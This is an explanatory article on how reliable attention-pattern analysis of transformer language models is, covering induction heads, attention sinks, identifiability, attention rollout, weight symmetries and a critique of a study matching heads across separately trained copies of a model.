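# How reliable attention-pattern analysis of transformer models is, and what it can show

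## Attention heads, attention patterns and the claims made about them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector for each token's position, updates these vectors layer by layer, and uses them to predict the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The attention part consists of several parallel units called attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights that determine how much it draws on each position it can reach. The table of these weights is the head's attention pattern.

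Researchers began studying attention patterns early because anyone can read them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts how the first studies found heads that linked verbs to their direct objects, or "her" to "lawyer". Such findings make it easy to name a head after the link it shows, and then to expect the same head in the next model. Whether either step is sound depends first on what a head computes.

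### From scores to a pattern

Write the vectors at the *n* positions of a text as the rows of a matrix $X$. A head has four weight matrices, which training sets. Three of them turn each row of $X$ into a query, a key and a value: $Q = XW_Q$, $K = XW_K$, $V = XW_V$. The attention pattern is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Entry $(i, j)$ of $QK^\top$ is the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, a score for how well the two match. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the total of its row, so that every row becomes a set of positive weights that sum to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the gradients in the softmax from vanishing during training. The head's output is $AVW_O$: at each position, a weighted average of the value vectors, which the fourth matrix maps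 back to the size of the model's own vectors.

Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones. The mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their attention weights are exactly zero.

Take the four tokens "red fox saw red" and a head with $d = 4$ whose queries and keys carry only position. The key at position $j$ has a 1 in slot $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The query at position $i$ has an 8 in slot $i-1$ and zeros elsewhere, except that the query at position 1, which has no predecessor, is all zeros. Each token's score with its predecessor is then 8, or 4 after division by $\sqrt{4}$, and every other score is 0. After the mask and the softmax, the pattern is this (each row shows where one token attends, rounded to two places):

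| | red (1) | fox (2) | saw (3) | red (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red (1) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fox (2) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| saw (3) | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0 |
| red (4) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The large weights lie one step below the diagonal, the pattern expected of a previous-token head. The largest weight in the table, the first token's 1.00 on itself, is uninformative. The mask leaves that token nothing else to attend to and the softmax makes the row sum to one, so the weight would be 1.00 whatever the token's query was.

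### What the head reads, and what it writes

The model adds the head's output to the vector at a position instead of replacing that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, the vector that the model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Every head and feed-forward layer reads from the stream and adds its result, and a last matrix turns the final sum into logits, one score for each possible next token.

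A head in a later layer attends to a position, which by then holds not only the word but also whatever earlier layers have added there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The tokens alone don't explain this, but the text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related information into the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

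Elhage and colleagues also split each head into two parts that can be studied separately. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, because the scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. The OV circuit, the product $W_VW_O$, alone determines what the head carries from the attended position and how it writes it. An attention pattern shows what the QK circuit did on one text and nothing about the OV circuit, so two heads with the same pattern can have opposite effects. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for heads that attend to the token likely to come next and make it more probable. In their models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads that attend to the same place and make that token less probable.

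### Two definitions of "induction head"

The previous-token head is named after its attention pattern. Olsson and colleagues score it by averaging the attention weights from each token to the one just before it, over a passage from the training data. The toy head above would score 0.96. The better-known induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. On "red fox saw red", it attends from the last "red" to "fox" and raises the logit of "fox". Researchers use two definitions of the induction head, which rely on different evidence.

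Elhage and colleagues described it by its mechanism, which they worked out in a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. One head cannot do induction alone. Its score for a pair of positions depends only on the vectors at those two positions, and nothing in the embedding of "fox" records that "red" came before it. The mechanism needs two heads in sequence:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies into each position a trace of the token before it. Position 2 now holds "fox" and also "preceded by red".
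2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its keys from those traces and its queries from the current tokens. The query at position 4 encodes "red", the key at position 2 encodes "preceded by red", and the match produces a high score.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "fox" from position 2 into the prediction at position 4.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the output of the earlier head enters the keys of the later one.

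In a model that small, researchers can multiply out the weight matrices and check each step. This is much harder in models with many layers and feed-forward parts, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. They generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times, and compute a prefix-matching score, which is the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. (Since a correction in September 2022, the published definition has this the wrong way round in places, but its worked pattern, [A][B]…[A] → [B], makes the meaning clear.) They also compute a copying score on a separate run of random tokens, which measures how much the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with other tokens. They classify a head as an induction head if both scores are high. The tokens are random so that a head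 cannot score well by attending to words that would fit the sentence.

In small attention-only models, the behavioural and mechanistic definitions of an induction head mostly identify the same heads. Olsson and colleagues found that their behavioural scores correlate well with measures computed from the weights of these models. In a large model, a high score shows that a head has the behaviour, but not what mechanism produces it. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, reports that many people mistakenly believe someone has worked out the mechanism in large models.

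The two-head mechanism does not fully explain what these heads do, even in two-layer models. In a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the heads' real attention patterns with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to prediction remained. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65%. Matching on two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained by these matching rules.

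Tests on random tokens also miss differences that matter on real text. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points to four heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that are all in the top 10% on both scores. Researchers who traced how that model chooses between two names to complete a sentence gave two of the four a quite different role from the other two. Other heads in the same model depend heavily on distant context but score low. Luger and colleagues compute their induction score on ordinary text, but it also misses cases because it counts only literal repeats. One of their heads attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching on the vowel sound. Its OV circuit copies as an ordinary induction head's would and only its QK circuit differs, so whether it is an induction head depends on the definition.

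### Description, function and generality

"Layer 5 has an induction head" can mean at least three things: that a head in layer 5 has a certain attention pattern, that the model depends on that head to continue repeated text, or that the head is of a type also found in other models. Papers easily switch between these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

A description states where a head attends. The evidence for it is the head's attention pattern over a broad, stated sample of text, with a comparison to show that the pattern is more than chance or an effect of position. The sample matters a great deal. Earlier work studied one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as part of how the model tracks the width of a line, because the head attends from one line break to the previous one. That description was correct for the text it came from, but when Luger and colleagues looked at a wider range of text,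 they found that the same head also linked the two halves of years ("1" and "776") and the pieces of long words ("interpret" and "ability"). They call such a head polysemantic, meaning that it carries out several unrelated behaviours.

A claim about function describes what a head does for the model. Testing it requires removing the head or changing its weights, then checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Removing a component's contribution is called ablation. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) first scored every head for prefix matching, which describes its attention pattern, and then tested function by ablating the top 1% and the top 3%. This impaired in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, far more than ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads. A further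 experiment left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one, which tests the induction pattern more narrowly than deleting whole heads.

The random heads matter here because removing parts of a network tends to do some harm, whatever the parts are for. Classifying a head as an induction head also does not guarantee that ablating it will have the expected effect. Among the small models of Olsson and colleagues, one with six layers has an induction head whose ablation moves their measure of in-context learning in the opposite direction from the rest, and they do not know why. They ran more than 50,000 ablations, all on small models, so they grade the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "strong, causal" for small attention-only models and "medium, correlational" for large ones.

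Without an intervention, an attention pattern can be judged only by how convincing it looks. Kadem and Zheng credit a 2019 paper by Wiegreffe and Pinter with separating two properties that readers of attention maps had confused. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. It can have one property without the other. For example, if a sentiment classifier attends to "dreadful", the attention pattern is a plausible explanation of its output whether or not that attention weight affected the output.

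Generality is the claim that other models have the same head. The natural way to test it is to compare several independently trained models, using a rule for matching their heads and an estimate of how good the best match would look by chance. The chance estimate is easy to forget, but it matters because the version of BERT (an early Google language model) most used in this work has 144 heads, and a search through that many will nearly always find one that resembles the target.

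### Random seeds and universality

Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the random seed. The seed often sets the order of the training text too. Two runs with the same architecture and data but different seeds produce what this literature calls retrained copies. Comparing them is the cleanest test of generality, because only the seed and the random choices it sets differ. Many comparisons are less controlled. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models of different sizes and designs, but all of them saw the same tokens in the same order, except in the runs that varied the dataset.

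Heads with the same layer and number in two separately trained copies of a model, such as head 6 of layer 9, do not necessarily do the same job. Textbooks describe the heads' results as stacked end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, exchanging the complete weights of heads 3 and 7 in a layer leaves the model's computation unchanged, so nothing in training ties a given job to a given head number. The weights inside a head have symmetries of their own. Any claim that two models share a head therefore has to be based on what the heads do.

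Universality is the hypothesis that different models learn the same features and circuits, where a circuit is a subset of a model's components that together carry out one behaviour. The strong form holds that the mechanisms are identical, while the weak form holds that models share only a family of solutions and that chance decides which one each model learns. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks of differing architectures to compose elements of mathematical groups, a task like combining rotations. They could fully characterise the family of circuits that the networks learn, but which circuits a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. At least on this task, only the weak form of universality held.

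Olsson and colleagues remark that the literature on attention heads often assumes universality without saying so. Their example is the widely accepted view that previous-token heads form in many language models. That view concerns attention patterns, while their own claim about induction heads also covers the QK and OV circuits. A pattern could recur in every model even if the mechanism behind it, or the way the rest of the network uses it, differed between models.

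This matters to anyone who checks a model by looking inside it. Kadem and Zheng give accountability in high-stakes domains as a reason for interpretability research, and Olsson and colleagues hope that it can help establish whether a model is safe. Suppose an auditor approves a loan-screening model because its heads attend to income and hardly attend to postcode. The auditor has treated a description of attention as a claim about function. The postcode may still have reached the decision through the feed-forward layers, or through another position where an earlier head had copied it. If the developer then retrains the model and the auditor checks the heads with the same numbers, those heads may do something different.

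## What the arithmetic of attention lets a pattern show

The equations of attention show, without any experiment, that attention weights don't measure influence. The auditor in the loan example was wrong to read them that way.

### A weight is not a contribution

For a single position $i$, the output of a head is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = xW_VW_O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the OV circuit makes from whatever position $j$ holds. Position $j$ adds the product of the two, and the attention pattern shows only one factor.

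Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a token whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a token whose vector has length 3. The first token adds a vector of length 0.09 and the second adds one of length 0.3. The second token's contribution is more than three times as long, even though its attention weight is a ninth of the first's.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole product, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$, which they call norm-based analysis. They applied it to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' lengths was 22% of the mean length. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

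This changed the interpretation of earlier reports that BERT's heads attend heavily to [SEP], a marker that separates stretches of text, but that changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at [SEP] tend to be short where the weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens), so the products of the two are small. They also found that BERT discounts common words by giving them shorter vectors, which attention patterns don't show. A word's rarity correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector and at only 0.06 with its attention weight.

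Length is also an incomplete measure. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel, and a long vector has no effect if no later layer uses the direction it points in. Norm-based analysis includes a factor in the head's output that attention weights omit, but it doesn't measure the effect on the model's prediction.

### Attention sinks

[SEP] in BERT is an attention sink, a position that receives much attention while contributing little. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token. Softmax helps explain why sinks form, because it makes the weights in each row sum to one. A head therefore cannot give every token zero weight, but it can add almost nothing to the output by placing its weight on a token with a near-zero value vector.

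With such a token at position 0, the head's output is $(1-\alpha_{i0})$ times a weighted average over the other tokens (*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, 2026). A sink weight $\alpha_{i0}$ of 0.95 therefore scales that average to 5% of its size.

The reasoning also runs the other way. Suppose a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on one position and its output is no longer than $\delta$. The other positions can cancel at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ of the sink's contribution, where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derive from this a limit on the sink's own value vector:

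$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink gets 95% of the attention, the output's length is at most 0.01, and no value vector is longer than 3, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.17.

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a softmax model needs a sink to solve one kind of task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. If it spread its attention over ordinary tokens at the other positions, it could output zero only by mapping their values to zero, which would leave it nothing to average at the trigger. A single softmax layer that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position. For models with several layers, the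 theorem shows only that at least one layer must do this at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a sink-free solution with ReLU attention, in which the weights don't have to sum to one.

The task is artificial, but Ran-Milo points to a head in Gemma 7B, a Google language model, that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tests this more directly in a trained language model with 124 million parameters. The ordinary version placed 6.0% of its attention on the first token, whose value vectors averaged 0.42 times the length of those at later positions. The researchers then added a phantom option to the softmax, which can absorb weight without being a token. Attention to the first token fell to 0.5%, and its value vectors became almost as long as those at later positions (0.99 times the length). This is good evidence that the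 sum-to-one rule produced that sink, although it comes from one training run of a small model.

Nearly all softmax transformers have attention sinks, but they seem to build them in different ways. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Meta's Llama-2-7B, the vector at the first token grows sharply at the same layer where the sink appears. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) suggests that this growth helps because the normalisation step before each attention layer turns these extreme vectors into nearly the same vector every time, which gives heads a stable key to match. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to particular components, but notes that each of these components is missing from some models that still have sinks.

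Researchers also disagree about the purpose of sinks. One explanation is that sinks keep the vectors at different positions from blending into each other over many layers. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) argues that heads could do this equally well by having each position attend to itself, and finds that such diagonal patterns are common in pretrained models.

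Some positions that look like sinks do contribute to a head's output. Fesser and colleagues examined DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and found two groups of heads in which nearly every position attends to the same one. In the first group, mostly in early and middle layers, the value vector at that position was less than a fifth of the usual length. In the second, mostly in deeper layers, the value vector had ordinary length, and the head broadcast nearly the same vector to every position. Setting the value to zero made little difference in the first group and a clear difference in the second. How often language models use heads that broadcast in this way is an open question, but attention concentrated on one position is not enough to conclude that a head is idle.

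### Different weights, same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, for long texts, a head's output does not determine its attention weights, even when the value vectors are known.

Different attention weights can give the same output. For example, if a head's value vectors are single numbers and a text has three tokens with the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2. A reader would conclude from the first pattern that the head focuses on the middle token, and from the second that it avoids it.

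The general argument is based on counting equations. Let $T$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$, so that the head's output is $AT$. Suppose we add a change $u$ to one row $a$ of the pattern $A$.

1. The output stays the same if $uT = 0$. Every value vector passes through a bottleneck of $d_v$ numbers (the head's value dimension), so $T$ has rank at most $d_v$, and $uT = 0$ amounts to at most $d_v$ independent equations in $n$ unknowns. The solutions form a null space of dimension at least $n - d_v$.
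2. The new weights must still sum to one, so the entries of $u$ must sum to zero. This is one more equation, which leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions.
3. The new weights must not be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them positive.

In BERT, $d_v$ is 64 and a text can have up to 512 tokens. At that length, the null space has at least 448 dimensions, or 447 if the weights must sum to one. At 128 tokens the minimums are 64 and 63, and at 64 tokens or fewer the null space may contain only the zero vector. With a causal mask, $n$ counts only the positions the token can attend to.

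The model computes only one pattern for a given text, but by the theorem, other patterns would have produced the same head output. Some features of a long pattern therefore do not affect the head's output, and an explanation of the output that relies on those features cannot be faithful.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, replied that the proof by Brunner and colleagues allows patterns that no head could produce. The proof requires only that each row be positive and sum to one. But the scores behind a pattern are dot products of queries and keys of length $d_k$, so the score matrix has rank at most $d_k$. To see how much this matters, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed 1,000 alternative patterns for each. Every alternative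 needed a score matrix of rank above 64, the head's maximum.

This weakens the result but does not overturn it. Random sampling would probably miss the rare alternatives that do have low rank, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that weights can still be non-unique. They suggest shortening the keys, which restricts the possible patterns further. Shorter keys did not reduce their classifiers' accuracy, which on the film reviews was 0.884 with keys of length 1 and 0.803 with the usual 64. They caution that harder tasks may need longer keys.

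Another response is to remove the part of the pattern that has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues define effective attention as the row $a$ minus its projection onto the null space of $T$. In the three-token example, both patterns become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These weights still give an output of 2, but they no longer sum to one, and in other cases some are negative, so they can't be read as shares. In BERT, effective attention diverges from raw attention as texts get longer, and the peak on [SEP] in the middle layers disappears. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, likewise found that effective attention is less associated with the separator on a set of standard language tasks.

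That fits the norm-based finding, because changing the weight on a token with a near-zero value vector barely changes the output. However, the two corrections give different results on short texts. With 64 tokens or fewer, effective attention in BERT is identical to raw attention, so [SEP] keeps its full weight even where its vector is very short.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, proposed a variant called efficient attention, which removes only those changes that also sum to zero. The resulting weights do sum to one, and in the three-token example both patterns become equal thirds. They also claim that the weights are never negative, which would make them a proper probability distribution, but with the values 0, 1 and 3 and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the projection gives 0.70, 0.43 and −0.13.

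### A position is not a word

People who label heads usually want to describe them in terms of words, but above the first layer, a head's input at each position also includes information that earlier layers added there. In an extreme case, a Claude head attended from "Ivory" to "a" because an earlier head had added information about Zambia at "a".

Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT by calculating how strongly the vector at each position responds to small changes in each input token. The median share of this response due to the position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. Even the last figure is well above an even split, which would be under 2% in texts averaging 58 tokens. But in the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the position's own in 30% of cases.

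A learned linear map, followed by a search for the nearest token in the same text, still recovered the original word from the last layer's vectors 93% of the time. A late head that attends to the position of "cabinets" may therefore be using the word itself or something an earlier layer added there, and the attention pattern is the same either way.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix $I$. The identity stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. Rollout then multiplies the layers together:

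$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right)$$

Suppose that in layer 1, position 2 attends only to position 1 and position 3 attends only to itself, and that in layer 2, position 3 attends only to position 2. The raw layer 2 pattern puts all of position 3's attention on position 2, but rollout gives 0.25 to the first word, 0.25 to the second and 0.5 to the third.

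To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural after phrases like "the key to the cabinets". They blanked out each input word in turn, measured how much the model's prediction changed, and compared these effects with the attention scores. In the last layer, the correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, raw attention did better, at 0.69 compared with 0.32 for rollout. They also tested a pretrained sentiment model, this time comparing the scores with gradients, and neither method did well (0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout).

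Rollout solves the mixing problem only under strong assumptions. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that it leaves out the value vectors, output matrices, normalisation and feed-forward layers. It therefore counts an attention sink's full weight as information. Rollout also splits weight equally between attention and the residual stream by convention, and it gives a head that writes very little the same share as one that writes a lot.

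Multiplying many such matrices also creates a pattern by itself. Each row of $R$ is a weighted average of rows from the layer below, and averaging tends to make rows alike. If every layer shrinks the largest difference between two rows by 30%, only 1.4% of that difference remains after twelve layers, and every position appears to draw on the same few words. Biccari and colleagues show that when this contraction is strong, rollout is close to a matrix with identical rows. They warn that this structure alone is no evidence that the model has learned anything, so the natural comparison is with rollout from an untrained model.

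Causal masks also bias rollout towards early positions, because more of the text can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before using rollout on models that generate text. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model, reported large artefacts at the last two patches of the input images, and suggested that the mask might be the cause.

Comparing rollout with other explanation methods doesn't show how accurate it is. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared it with five other methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and found an average rank correlation of 0.17. But the five methods agreed even less with each other (0.11), and Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods is no measure of quality. Blanking out words is a better check because it at least measures a change in the model's output.

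### Symmetries of the weights

Comparing two models' weights instead of their attention patterns also fails, because many different sets of weights define exactly the same model.

Exchanging two heads within a layer is the simplest case, since the layer only adds up their outputs. The weights inside each head have a continuous version of the same freedom. Let $R$ now be any rotation matrix, so that $RR^\top = I$, and replace $W_Q$ with $W_QR$ and $W_K$ with $W_KR$. The scores become

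$$XW_QR\,(XW_KR)^\top = XW_Q\,RR^\top W_K^\top X^\top = XW_QW_K^\top X^\top$$

which are the scores the head had before. For example, the query (2, 1) and the key (3, 0) have the dot product 6. Turning both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2) and (0, 3), whose dot product is also 6. Someone comparing the numbers one by one would call these two different heads. The value and output matrices can absorb a rotation in the same way, since $W_VR\,R^\top W_O = W_VW_O$. Many recent models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and these keep only the rotations that commute with that step.

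Comparing the products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$ avoids differences due to rotations inside a head, but the products still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, which can differ between models. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's function unchanged, provided that the normalisation layers treat all directions alike.

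*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that separately trained models do differ in this way. McCann fitted the best rotation between the residual streams of copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, that were trained with different seeds. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. A dictionary of features learned from one copy described another copy's activations worse than predicting their average did, and applying the rotation restored most of its accuracy. This is one preprint on small models, and it doesn't show how well the result holds in larger ones.

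Attention patterns do not depend on any of these coordinates. Their rows and columns are token positions, which are the same in any two models that tokenize a text the same way, so researchers can compare patterns directly, for instance by cosine similarity, once they have a rule for pairing heads. A close match means that two heads attend similarly on that text, but their OV circuits may still differ. A poor match is also ambiguous, because different patterns can give the same output on long texts, and models trained to match brackets can succeed with patterns that look nearly random.

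## Matching heads between separately trained copies of one model

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked whether separate training runs of the same architecture on the same data produce the same attention heads. They proposed a rule for pairing heads between models and applied it to about 1,200 small language models.

Bali and colleagues trained models in 26 configurations. Of these, 24 cover every combination of layer count (2, 4 or 8), heads per layer (8 or 16), feed-forward layers (with or without) and training algorithm (Adam or AdamW). Adam is a standard choice, and AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The team trained 50 copies of each of these 24 on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two configurations are the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads and 124 million parameters. The team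 trained five copies of each on 9 billion tokens.

### The stability score

Bali and colleagues pick one copy as the anchor and score each of its heads in four steps.

1. They run a prompt $p$ through the anchor and another copy. They then compare the pattern of an anchor head $h$ with the pattern of a head $g$ in the same layer of the other copy. They flatten each pattern, writing its rows end to end as one long vector, and take the cosine of the two vectors:

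$$s(h,g;p) = \frac{A_h(p)\cdot A_g(p)}{\lVert A_h(p)\rVert\,\lVert A_g(p)\rVert}$$

2. They average over the set of prompts $P$:

$$\bar{s}(h,g) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} s(h,g;p)$$

3. They keep the best match among the heads in that layer $l$ of copy $n$:

$$s_h^{(n)} = \max_{g \,\in\, \text{layer } l \text{ of copy } n} \bar{s}(h,g)$$

4. They average over the $N-1$ other copies, which gives the stability score of the head:

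$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n} s_h^{(n)}$$

Attention weights are never negative, so the score ranges from 0, where the two heads never attend to the same place, to 1, where their patterns are identical. The order of the heads within a layer doesn't affect the maximum, so it doesn't matter if the copies number their heads differently. The main experiments used 100 prompts written by ChatGPT, which was asked for 15 to 80 tokens each, in forms including stories, recipes, meeting notes and code.

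The score measures only where a head attends. Bali and colleagues say they compare the subspace that a head "attends to and writes into", but none of the four formulas includes the OV circuit, so two heads with opposite effects can still score 1.

### Where heads match and where they don't

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and feed-forward layers, trained with Adam, the average stability of heads is about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Other deep configurations show the same dip. The least stable layer of the 8- and 12-layer models lies between 40% and 80% of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widens as models get deeper.

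An average of 0.70 could mean that a head has a near-perfect counterpart in 70% of the copies and nothing like it in the rest, in which case whether the head forms at all would depend on chance. It could also mean that every copy has a roughly similar head. The average doesn't distinguish these two cases, which have quite different implications for the universality hypothesis.

Matching heads only within a layer could also produce the dip, if the same head formed in layer 4 of one copy and layer 6 of another. This is possible because *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that the layer of previous-token heads varies considerably between seeds. Bali and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with every head in the other copy as a candidate. The scores rose slightly, as they must with more candidates, but the dip remained. Most best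 matches still came from the same layer, though matches for middle-layer heads came from neighbouring layers more often than matches for early and late heads did.

Training with AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward layers and in all the attention-only models. It made little difference in shallow models with feed-forward layers. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, stayed nearly the same. The comparison with Adam is clean for models of up to 8 layers because both sets of runs use the same learning rate. At GPT-2-small size, the published learning rate for AdamW is twice that for Adam, so weight decay may not explain all of the increase in stability.

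Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. They calculated this correlation across the layers of each model, so each correlation has only one data point per layer. With two layers, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. With four, eight or twelve layers, its absolute value must exceed about 0.95, 0.71 or 0.58 to reach the usual 5% significance level, and only 4 of the 18 deeper configurations reach it. All 18 correlations are negative, so the association is probably real, but query weights and stability may both vary with depth.

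The study's most striking claim, that unstable heads in deeper layers matter more than their stable neighbours, has less evidence to support it. Bali and colleagues zeroed the output of each head in the anchor, measured how much perplexity rose, and correlated the rise with stability across the heads of each layer. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, with a negative trend overall. Each correlation rests on the 8 to 16 heads in one layer of one copy. With 8 heads, a correlation weaker than 0.71 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. In the plain-language summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* for the ICML conference, they limit the claim to "some deeper layers". These results justify a larger test, but they are too weak to show that the most important heads are the hardest to replicate.

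### How similar unrelated heads look

Interpreting a stability of 0.70 requires a null baseline, the score that heads with nothing in common would get. Bali and colleagues report no such baseline in the paper or its appendices. They did not match heads against untrained models, randomly chosen partners or shuffled patterns. However, we can calculate from their definition of stability what some idealised pairs of heads would score.

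Take a head that always attends to the previous token and a head that always attends to the first token. The causal mask leaves token 1 nothing but itself, and the token before token 2 is the first token, so the two heads agree on the first two rows of the pattern and on no others. Each row contains a single 1. On $n$ tokens, the dot product of the flattened patterns is therefore 2, each vector has length $\sqrt{n}$, and the cosine is

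$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n}} = \frac{2}{n}$$

On the four tokens of "red fox saw red", these two unrelated heads would have a similarity of 0.5. The same kind of calculation gives the cosines for other pairs:

| Two heads with different behaviour | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token; first token | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Previous token; equal weight on every available token | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
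| 0.8 on the first token and 0.2 on the previous one; 0.8 on the first token and 0.2 on the current one | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts to lengths of 5 to 50 words separated by spaces, which they call tokens. Stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, most of all in the middle layers. They attribute the fall to more varied interactions between tokens in longer text. But short prompts also inflate the similarity of heads that don't match. This inflation fades as prompts get longer, while a head with a true counterpart scores close to 1 at any length. Stability would then fall most in the middle layers simply because they contain the most unmatched heads. Plotting the similarity of randomly paired heads at each length would show how much of the fall comes from this fading inflation.

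As the last row of the table shows, two heads that share an attention sink look almost identical even if they attend differently to every other token, and longer prompts don't solve this. The stronger the sinks in these models, the more this inflated the scores, but Bali and colleagues do not report sink strength. Repeating the comparison without the first token would be an easy way to check.

Weight decay might also raise the score without making the copies learn the same heads. Smaller query and key weights produce smaller attention scores, which the softmax turns into more even patterns. If two heads spread their attention evenly, their patterns have a cosine of 1, even if their values carry different information. This would explain both the benefit of AdamW and the association with query weights. Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW reduces the size of the heads' outputs, but that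 result fits either explanation.

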